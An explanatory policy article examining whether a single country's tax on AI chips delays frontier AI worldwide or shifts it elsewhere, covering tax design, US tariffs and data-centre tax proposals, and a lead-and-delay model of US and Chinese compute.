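# Whether a chip tax imposed by one country slows AI worldwide or only in that country

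## AI chips, the frontier and what a chip tax is

An AI chip tax is a government charge on the processors used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The tax applies only within the country that imposes it, but a company in one country can train a system in a second country on chips from a third. If only one country taxes AI chips, the tax might delay the world's best AI system, or it might only change where that system is built.

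Opponents of such taxes tend to expect AI development to move elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, makes the most categorical version of this argument, claiming that a US tax on AI computing would not hinder AI development globally and would only direct investment and innovation elsewhere. PYMNTS reported a more cautious view from Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, that heavy taxation could push US development overseas. ITIF's claim is about the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist anywhere at a given time. Judging it requires knowing what the chips do, who buys them, and which of several different things "slowing AI" might mean.

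### The chips and the people who handle them

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to process text, images or other data by multiplying and adding. Training adjusts those numbers gradually, using an enormous body of examples. Running the finished system, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic but leaves the numbers unchanged. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands at once is faster than one that does each very quickly but one at a time. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many at once. The best-known type descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers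 began to train neural networks on GPUs.

The same authors list three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute requires physical chips that only a few firms make and that must be shipped. This is why people who want to influence the pace of AI often focus on chips.

Frontier training uses tens of thousands of AI chips at once because training with only a few would take too long. The leading systems train on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A run that keeps 50,000 chips busy for 100 days would take a single chip about 13,700 years. The chips must also exchange partial results throughout the run, so developers group them in large clusters, usually on one site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware,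 estimates that one Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 of Amazon's own AI chips at the end of 2025.

Google designs the architecture of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Broadcom, a chip designer, works out the physical layout and places the order with TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or manufacturer of chips to other firms' designs. High-bandwidth memory, a stacked memory that comes mainly from South Korean and US firms, is placed beside the processor. Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom and installs them in its data centres. It uses many of them itself and rents others through its cloud business to AI developers such as Anthropic. Nvidia's chips, which supply over 60% of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count, take a similar route, except that Nvidia sells to any buyer that can pay and that export law allows. TSMC manufactures almost every leading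 AI chip.

Much of the compute that AI developers use belongs to cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute they use separately from the compute they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. A chip tax in one country therefore falls on whoever buys hardware there, who may not be the developer whose progress the government wants to affect.

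The number of chips is a poor measure of compute, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's rated peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Developers now widely use this low-precision format in training and inference. Google's TPU v7 is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from these ratings. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

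### How the tax works

Legally, a chip tax is usually either an excise, which is a tax on one kind of good, or an import duty. The United States has had a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, with exemptions, since January 2026 (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). A chip tax applies once, when someone buys the hardware, while a compute tax usually falls on the computing power that developers use, and a token tax falls on each use of a finished model.

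A tax on new purchases leaves every chip already in place untaxed. But when total compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of it, so the tax soon covers most of the compute in the country.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes ad valorem taxes, which are a percentage of the price, from per-unit taxes, which are a fixed sum per unit. For a chip tax, the unit could be a chip or a measure of performance. The choice matters more for AI chips than for petrol, because the price per unit of compute varies so much. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. A 25% tax on an H100 at that price would be $6,250. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, so its tax at the same rate would be $3,000 per chip, or only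 about $1,300 per H100-equivalent. A company that designs its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's margin, so it also avoids much of an ad valorem tax. A flat tax of $10,000 per chip would be proportionally heavier on cheaper chips, adding 83% to the price of the TPU and 25% to that of a $40,000 Nvidia chip.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip sells for $38,000 to $49,000. If a 25% ad valorem tax is put on a $40,000 chip, the effect on the buyer depends on pass-through, the share of the tax that raises the buyer's price instead of reducing the seller's margin.

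With full pass-through, Nvidia keeps its price at $40,000 per chip, the government collects $10,000 and the buyer pays $50,000. A buyer with $4 billion to spend gets 80,000 chips instead of 100,000.

With half pass-through, Nvidia cuts its own price to about $35,600. The tax on that is about $8,900, and the buyer pays about $44,400, which is $4,400 more than before. The same $4 billion now buys 90,000 chips. (Both cases hold the budget fixed. A buyer who thinks the race for AI is worth winning might find more money, and a nervous one might spend less.)

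Nvidia could afford this cut, but might not choose to make it. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, a slightly older chip of the same family, costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia would still collect more than five times that after the cut. If every country levied the tax, sellers would have no untaxed buyers and might well absorb part of it. If only one country levies it, and buyers elsewhere will take the chips at the old price, sellers have little reason to offer the taxed buyers a discount. Pass-through of a one-country tax should therefore be high as long as chips are scarce.

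High pass-through is desirable in a tax meant to slow AI, because it is how the tax works. Faivre and Cen say that corrective taxes in general reduce demand by raising the price buyers pay. A tax that the seller absorbed entirely would raise revenue without changing the number of chips.

A chip tax raises the cost of developing AI by less than the tax rate, even if sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers. Atlantic Council's *Why tariffs on AI hardware could undermine US competitiveness* cites research finding that chips and other server parts make up about half the cost of training models and running experiments. If all of that hardware became 25% more expensive, the total cost would rise by about 12.5%. The actual increase would be smaller because the tax applies only to the chips.

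### Why tax chips at all

The argument for taxing chips to slow AI is the standard economic argument about external costs. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that when an activity harms people outside it, those who profit will do too much of it, and that a tax can make them take the harm into account. Faivre and Cen include "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI firms shift onto others. On this view, a developer that advances the frontier quickly collects the profit, while everyone shares the risk of a disaster, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which each continues because it reasons that its own restraint would change nothing. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him, reports that Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, though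 as a way to fund safety research.

Chips are a rough proxy for that danger. A carbon tax can charge by the tonne because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the damage of one. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AI risk does not add up this way, because the first company to train a new generation of model imposes a significant risk on the world, and each company that later develops a similar or weaker model imposes a somewhat lower one. More expensive compute does not necessarily make developers more careful either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models evenly matched developers who divide their resources between performance and safety. In that model, a higher price of compute promotes safety only if the production of performance scales faster than the production of safety.

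Most of the AI taxes that politicians proposed in 2026 have aims other than slowing AI. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveys bills and drafts that would tax data centres' receipts, their electricity or the tokens that models process, and would spend the money on displaced workers, job programmes, housing or infrastructure. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI.

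Some supporters do want a slowdown, but usually of job losses. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes them as one of two camps of supporters. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a remark that *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* disputes. Slowing automation means getting firms to use less AI, which is different from slowing developers' progress on the next frontier system. A tax could easily do either one without the other.

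### Three outcomes that people confuse

Debates about a national chip tax treat three possible effects as one: the tax could delay the best AI systems in the taxing country, delay the best in the world, or shrink the taxing country's lead over a rival. A lead here means the time between one country having its best systems and another having equally capable ones.

In this example, country A taxes chips and country B does not. The table gives the month in which each country reaches a specific AI capability, without the tax and then with it. The capability could be doing a month of a software engineer's work unaided, for example. All the numbers are invented.

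| Situation | A gets there | B gets there | World's first | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trails, and its developers buy fewer chips | 36 → 42 | 24 → 24 | 24 → 24 | none |
| A trails but makes the chips, and taxes only exports | 36 → 36 | 24 → 30 | 24 → 30 | none |
| A leads; its developers keep their research chips, other buyers in A cut back, and the spare chips go to B | 24 → 24 | 36 → 30 | 24 → 24 | 12 → 6 |
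| A leads; its developers buy fewer chips, and B gains none | 24 → 30 | 36 → 36 | 24 → 30 | 12 → 6 |

In the top row, A slows only itself, because A never determined the world's date. The exporting country slows the world without slowing its own developers. Where A's spare chips go to B, A loses half its lead even though its own schedule and the world's stay the same. The Atlantic Council's analysis raises a similar concern, that broad US tariffs on semiconductors would lower prices for Chinese competitors. All three results occur together only in the bottom row, which many people seem to have in mind when they say that a tax "slows AI".

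The six-month delays in the table are not forecasts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes, rather than measures, that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used, so halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. If a developer's research compute stayed at 80% of what it would have been without the tax, as the fully passed-through tax above might suggest, research would run at about 89% of its untaxed pace, and twelve months of progress would take a little over thirteen months. A developer could also protect its research by giving customers less compute, and the tax would then hardly slow the frontier. Gan's paper is largely about that choice between customers and research.

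ITIF claims that the US position would weaken while the world frontier barely slowed. It is hard for both to happen when the country imposing the tax leads. If A's best systems slip from month 24 to month 30, the world frontier stays on schedule only if someone else's systems are ready in month 24. Either B must make up its entire twelve-month deficit, or A's own companies must do the work on chips outside A, where the tax doesn't apply.

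## Which buyers a national chip tax reaches

Whether a country's own companies can buy untaxed chips abroad depends on where its government collects the tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists data-centre operators, chip importers and chip exporters as those who could pay a chip tax to the government. For frontier AI, it matters more which developers would face a higher price and which could buy the same chip untaxed.

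### Four places to collect the tax

A government can tax chips when they enter the country, when a factory makes them, when they leave the country, or when a data centre uses them.

With an import duty, the importer pays at the border and usually passes the cost on to whoever uses the chips located in that country, whatever the user's nationality. A European company that rents chips in Virginia therefore pays the US duty indirectly. A US company that ships chips straight from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't pay it, and neither do buyers of domestically made chips. AI chips often arrive inside finished servers, so a duty only on loose chips wouldn't cover many of them.

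A tax on manufacture falls on the factory, or on the company that first sells the chip, wherever the chip goes next. Buyers in every country then face the higher price, except those who can get comparable chips made outside the taxing country.

An export tax applies only to chips that leave the country, so domestic buyers don't pay it unless they are buying chips for their data centres abroad.

The operator pays a tax on data centres, usually every year. The tax can cover chips that the operator bought before it began, as well as chips from domestic factories. It does not cover data centres in other countries, even those that serve customers in the taxing country.

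Import duties and data-centre taxes are destination taxes, since they depend on where the chip is used. A manufacture tax depends on where the chip is made, so it is an origin tax. An export tax is an origin tax that exempts home buyers, and combining it with an equal tax on domestic sales would reach the same buyers as a manufacture tax. If a government taxed manufacture but refunded the tax on every exported chip, it would have a destination tax.

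In the table below, the United States imposes each tax. The import and data-centre rows assume chips from Taiwan. The manufacture and export rows assume chips from a US factory, because the United States can't tax a factory in Taiwan.

| Where the US collects the tax | US developer at home | Same developer in Malaysia | European firm in Europe | Chinese firm in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | pays | escapes | escapes | escapes |
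| Manufacture | pays | pays | pays | pays, if US law lets it buy |
| Export | escapes | pays | pays | pays, if US law lets it buy |
| Data-centre use | pays | escapes | escapes | escapes |

(The Malaysian column has a complication that has nothing to do with tax. Since 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, a US rule has required licences for sending advanced chips there, with an exception for certain US-related parties.)

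ITIF's objection, that a US tax would only push investment elsewhere, applies to the two destination taxes. It is much weaker against a manufacture tax, which the US developer would still pay after moving to Malaysia. But the United States has few chip factories to tax. According to the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the US Commerce Department found that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. That figure covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and washing machines.

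### Charges on chips for China

The first US charge on AI chips fell on foreign buyers. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip, both weaker than those companies' best products. It reversed that decision in July. On 6 August, according to the Tax Policy Center, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive agreed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Trump had asked for 20%. The Commerce Department approved the export licences two days later, and AMD accepted the same terms.

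The charge applied only to revenue from particular chips sold to China, so it did not reach buyers in other countries. If the sellers had passed on the whole charge, Chinese buyers would have paid about 17.6% more, because a seller that keeps 85 cents of each dollar must charge $1.176 to keep a dollar. One Wall Street research firm expected the government to collect about $2 billion, which implies sales of around $13 billion.

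This tax replaced a ban, so it let Chinese companies buy more compute than before, though it would slow China's AI compared with free trade. The Tax Policy Center expected the chip sales to speed up Chinese AI development. It attributes several conflicting aims to Trump, including raising revenue, keeping the United States dominant in AI and constraining China.

The arrangement also had a constitutional problem. Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Neither the companies nor the administration called the payment a tax, and a voluntary payment might not count as one. The Tax Policy Center doubts the payment was voluntary, because the companies could not get their licences without agreeing to pay.

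Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a better chip than the H20, to China if the government got 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the administration found a way to collect that share as an import duty. It required China-bound chips to travel from Taiwan through the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips*. The chips are imports when they arrive, and Trump's proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict or tax imports that threaten national security.

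An importer that re-exports goods can normally reclaim most of the duty, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules that out, so the government keeps the money when the chip goes on to China. The US import duty therefore reaches foreign buyers, as an export tax would.

A buyer could argue that the duty is effectively an export tax. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, partly supports this argument. It interprets the duty as applying in practice to chips that aren't for the US supply chain, and as essentially carrying out Trump's promise about the H200. The government could answer that the duty falls due on entry, before any export, and that it also applies to chips passing through on their way to other countries. The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes strictly.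 In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it held that a general federal tax on certain insurance premiums could not apply to policies covering goods on their way abroad. It is unclear whether the Court would apply the ban as strictly to an import duty.

### What the January duty leaves out

Exemptions remove most of the same duty for buyers inside the United States. It doesn't apply to covered chips for US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, industrial machinery or the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* defines a qualifying data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, and a qualifying startup as one with annual revenue below $1 billion. A frontier developer's new site easily meets the data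 centre threshold. A smaller commercial data centre might have to pay the duty unless it fits another exemption.

Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of processing units brought into the United States in the first half of 2026, and attributed this to the data-centre exemption. At 25%, the duty on all of them would have been $35.8 billion.

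The exemption can't be the whole explanation, because the duty covers so few chips. According to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026), the duty applies to a chip, or a product containing it, only if the chip's "total processing performance" is between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, and its memory speed is within matching limits. This measure comes from US export controls and multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 falls in the lower range and AMD's MI325X in the upper.

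Both bands have a ceiling, so a sufficiently powerful chip avoids the duty. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with faster memory. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so it must score above 32,000. Both it and Nvidia's newer chips are far above the ceilings. If Trump ended the data-centre exemption and changed nothing else, a developer buying the newest hardware would still pay no duty.

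The duty's stated purposes are to encourage domestic chipmaking and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, not to slow AI. The proclamation includes a promise to use imported chips where they "accelerate AI innovation in the United States".

The exemption may not last. The proclamation told the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the department had not published the report by 27 August. Stan also relays an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, that applying the 25% rate to data centres would cost the US economy about $90 billion a year and cause roughly $450 billion of planned capacity to be cancelled, delayed or built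 elsewhere. The association's members would pay much of this duty, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of its estimate. The $450 billion also includes both cancelled data centres, which would reduce the world's compute, and those built elsewhere, which might not.

### The wider tariffs

The United States has been preparing a broader duty since the January proclamation, which describes a second phase with "significant" tariffs on semiconductors, the machines that make them and products that contain them. According to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*, which relays details Politico reported in August 2026, the tariffs could cover data-centre servers, laptops and games consoles, with rates and import caps that vary by country. A company could import some chips duty-free, and this allowance would grow with the chipmaking capacity it committed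 to build in the United States.

How much such a tariff would slow AI depends on the size of the allowance. A company with an allowance of 100,000 chips that wants 120,000 pays duty on the last 20,000, and might decide not to buy them. The allowance saves it money on the first 100,000 but doesn't make additional chips cheaper. If its allowance were 150,000, the duty would not affect its purchases. A government that wanted more factories without slowing AI would try to make the allowances generous.

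On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs, according to the Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Taiwan, the most important supplier, already has special terms under a January trade agreement with the United States, which includes $250 billion of new Taiwanese investment there. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) says the agreement ties tariff relief to new US factories. Taiwan's cabinet says its chips will enter duty-free within a quota and face a duty of at most 15% beyond it, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese news report. The duty on a $40,000 chip from Taiwan would therefore be at most $6,000, even beyond the quota.

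In late November 2026 the wider tariffs were still only a plan, and the Taiwanese cabinet said the United States had not yet announced the rates. On 25 November the administration proposed new tariffs on goods from 14 economies under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, but these would largely spare AI hardware. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* lists chips and servers among the exempt goods, although technology imports from China would face up to 10% more. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) describes the exempt products from Taiwan and South Korea as crucial to the AI build-out. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027.

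A White House spokesman defended the wider chip tariffs as a way to bring manufacturing back to the United States. The industry objected that the tariffs would slow AI.

### Senator Wyden's tax on data centres

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax the data centres that house the chips. In August 2026 the committee's Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* set out an excise tax, at a "low single-digit rate", on the gross receipts (all income before costs) of data-centre operators in the United States.

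Wyden followed this white paper in October with draft legislation that left the rate "to be determined" but proposed a higher rate for data centres that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10%.

A tax on receipts is hard to compare with a tax on chips, but an example shows the rough scale. Suppose an operator earns $15,000 a year from each $40,000 chip for five years. A 3% tax on receipts would cost $450 a year, or $2,250 in total, about as much as a one-time chip tax of 5.6%. At Gallego's 10% rate, the total would be $7,500, equivalent to a chip tax of almost 19%.

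Even a low tax on receipts can be a heavy burden for a business with thin margins. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation calculate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a 4% tax on receipts could take 40% of net income from a company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar as profit, and 200% from one that keeps 2 cents.

Wyden would also stop new data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment from taxable income in the first year. This would work like a small tax on chips. At the 21% corporate rate, deducting a $40,000 chip immediately saves $8,400 in tax. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the same saving would be worth about $7,250 at 8% interest. The difference is close to 3% of the chip's price.

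The white paper excludes internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators from the tax. It also exempts the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024, except for the largest operators. An eligible site with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 therefore pays 20% less tax.

A tax on receipts could easily have missed frontier training, because no customer pays when Google trains a model in its own data centre. Wyden's staff deal with this by assigning large operators a minimum level of taxable receipts, based on what a data centre costs to run, including part of the cost of its equipment, plus a profit margin. The rule could apply to any company with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, or to a site where one customer uses more than half of the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centres. Frontier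 developers would find this hard to avoid inside the United States.

They would not pay outside the United States. The white paper leaves foreign data centres that serve US customers for "further consideration", and Lautz and colleagues warn that the proposal might drive investment overseas. Wyden's staff would, however, tax any service that an orbiting data centre provides to a US customer, if necessary by withholding part of the customer's payment. The same rule could cover data centres in Malaysia, which would change the Malaysian entry in the bottom row of the table from "escapes" to "pays" when a US developer rents its chips there. Taxing a developer that owned the foreign site would require a further rule.

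The proposed tax is meant to raise money to help workers and communities that AI harms. The people proposing it say it "will not end data center development". It has a better chance of becoming law than most such proposals because Wyden will chair the committee from January 2027. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) says that removing tax breaks could pass more easily than the excise tax.

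These four measures are weak evidence about a tax designed to delay frontier AI, because none of them was meant to slow AI. Three were designed to protect or at least tolerate the domestic build-out, and the 15% arrangement did not affect it. A tax meant to delay frontier AI would have to cover the newest chips and the largest data centres, which the January duty is designed to spare.

### Taxing chips that never enter the United States

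The Constitution's ban on taxing exports restricts how a US tax could reach buyers abroad, but Congress may still tax manufacture. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on the manufacture of a type of cheese, even though the maker had produced it for export. By the same reasoning, Congress could tax every AI chip made in the US, including those for foreign customers, as long as it didn't single out exports.

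Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The US Constitution bans taxes on goods exported "from any State", but on its plain wording the ban doesn't cover chips that Nvidia sells directly from Taiwan to Germany, for example, because they were never in a US state. It also matters little that the sale happens abroad, since Congress already taxes US companies on some of their foreign income. Congress could therefore probably tax a US designer's worldwide chip sales, although no such tax exists for a court to rule on.

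A US president could not easily tax chips shipped between other countries without Congress. Section 232 applies to imports, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany isn't a US import. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that Trump could not use an economic emergency to impose across-the-board tariffs without Congress. The administration could make more chips pass through the United States, as it did with those bound for China, but it would need a legal basis for requiring this.

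A US tax on chip designers' sales would also reach the US developer in Malaysia and the European firm, as long as they bought from a US designer. It would cover most of the world's AI compute through Nvidia's chips alone. It would be close to an origin tax, but based on where the chip's designer is located rather than where the chip is made.

If Congress taxed only sales by the US parent company, Nvidia could sell through a foreign subsidiary, so the tax would have to cover subsidiaries too. Amazon designs chips for its own use and doesn't sell them to itself at a market price, so the tax would need an assumed price, much as Wyden's tax needs assumed receipts. Chips from foreign designers such as Huawei would remain untaxed. Taiwan could tax Nvidia's chips at the factory without these complications, but Congress can't make that decision for Taiwan.

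## How a delay in the leading country affects the world's best systems

If the country with the best AI systems taxes chips, and its developers pay the tax rather than move abroad, their next system arrives late. Whether the world's best systems are delayed equally depends on how far the nearest untaxed rival is behind the leader and how much that rival relies on the leader's work.

### The lead-and-delay model

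A simple model has three quantities, L, d and f. Before the tax, the leader is L months ahead of the follower. The tax delays the leader by d months. It also delays the follower by a fraction f of d, because the follower learns from the leader's systems and has to wait longer for them.

Take a capability that the leader would have reached in month 0 and the follower in month L. With the tax, the leader reaches it in month d and the follower in month L + f·d. The world gets it from whoever is first, so:

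world delay = min(d, L + f·d)

The leader's remaining lead is the follower's date minus the leader's:

remaining lead = L − (1 − f)·d

A negative remaining lead means the rival is ahead. The table uses L = 7, close to the measured US lead over China.

| Delay at home (d) | Fraction reaching the follower (f) | World delay | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3 months | 4 months |
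| 12 months | 0 | 7 months | none; the rival leads by 5 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 12 months | 1 month |

In the first row, the rival needs seven months, so the delayed leader still finishes first, in month 3, and the whole world waits three months. In the second row, the rival finishes in month 7, five months before the leader, so a heavier tax would put the leader further behind without delaying the world any more. In the third row, the rival is also delayed, by six months, and finishes in month 13, just after the leader.

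The leading country stays ahead as long as its delay, d, is shorter than L / (1 − f), where L is its lead over the second-place country and f is the share of the delay that also affects that country. With a seven-month lead, the limit is seven months if f is 0, 14 months if f is 0.5, and 28 months if f is 0.75. Below the limit, the world's best systems are delayed by the same amount as the leader's.

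If the tax diverts spare chips to the follower, a form of leakage, the follower speeds up. In the model, f is then negative, and the leader can delay for less time before the follower catches up.

### From less compute to months of delay

The delay from a chip tax is the time that growth takes to make up the lost compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the tax removes a share c of it, then:

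delay in months = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − c)) / ln(g)

At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI reports, a 20% cut in compute causes a delay of about 2.2 months, because compute has to grow by a quarter to make up for it. After a 50% cut, compute has to double, which takes about seven months. If budgets are fixed and the tax is fully passed on to buyers, a 25% tax causes a 20% cut and a 100% tax causes a 50% cut.

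Growth in total AI chip capacity has slowed recently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts it at 2.6-fold in a year. That figure compares all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When growth is slower, the same cut causes a longer delay.

| Yearly growth | 20% less compute | 50% less compute |
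|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.3-fold | 2.2 months | 7.0 months |
| Compute 2.6-fold | 2.8 months | 8.7 months |
| Compute 3.3-fold, algorithms threefold | 1.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Compute 2.6-fold, algorithms threefold | 1.3 months | 4.0 months |

The lower two rows assume that better algorithms let developers do three times as much each year with the same compute. In the third row, the combined gain from compute and algorithms is then 9.9-fold a year, so developers who lose half their compute need 3.6 months to make up for it.

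That is probably too optimistic for the developers, because it assumes that they find better algorithms just as fast with fewer chips. They test new ideas by running experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that experiments take most of AI laboratories' compute spending. If algorithms fall behind by as many months as compute does, a 50% cut delays the developers by the full seven months. With 3.3-fold growth, the realistic delay from that cut is therefore about 3.6 to seven months.

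Under Gan's square-root assumption, the total delay for a developer with 20% less compute approaches 2.2 months but never exceeds it. The developer's compute is still increasing, so at any moment it is working at the pace it would otherwise have reached 2.2 months earlier.

A fixed tax rate therefore causes a one-time delay in the growth of the taxing country's compute. The delay builds gradually because chips already in place are untaxed. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the tax reduces the number of new chips by 20%, the delay is about 1.5 months after one year and two months after two years, and it levels off at about 2.2 months. Compute then grows as fast as it did before the tax.

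If the tax lowers the growth rate itself, the delay d increases every year. Suppose growth in compute falls from 3.3-fold to 3-fold a year. Compute due after one year then arrives about one month late, and compute due after five years arrives more than five months late. If growth falls to 2.5-fold, d increases by about 3.6 months a year, and a leader seven months ahead of an independent rival falls behind in less than two years.

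A government could lower growth by raising the tax rate every year. To hold growth at threefold with budgets unchanged, the tax would have to be about 10% in the first year, 21% in the second and 61% in the fifth. A flat tax on each H100-equivalent would become a larger share of the price without any change in the law. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a tax that is 10% of the price of a unit of compute now would be about 37% in five years. Even a fixed percentage might lower growth if developers pay for new chips with what they earn from old ones.

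### How much compute each country has

The United States is currently the only plausible leader in this model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records from around the world and data on domestic production.

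The US share of new compute seems to be growing. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average, so its share of the compute was under 10%. Epoch AI had earlier used a different method, counting large clusters of AI chips, and found about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025.

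Chinese companies also use chips in data centres abroad, many of them in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these supplied about a fifth of their compute in November 2026. Customs records can also miss smuggled chips. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. China's effective share is therefore probably somewhat above 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, but claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

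Ownership is a third measure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This nearly matches the US share by location, but partly by coincidence, since these companies have data centres in many countries and other companies own chips in the United States.

If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 20 months to reach the leader's present level. China's AI systems are much less than 20 months behind the leader's.

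### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures China's lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed US models by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, came to a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to the US models of the day, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening, while the index of Artificial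 Analysis, an independent testing company, showed it holding fairly steady, so the trend depends on which tests one uses.

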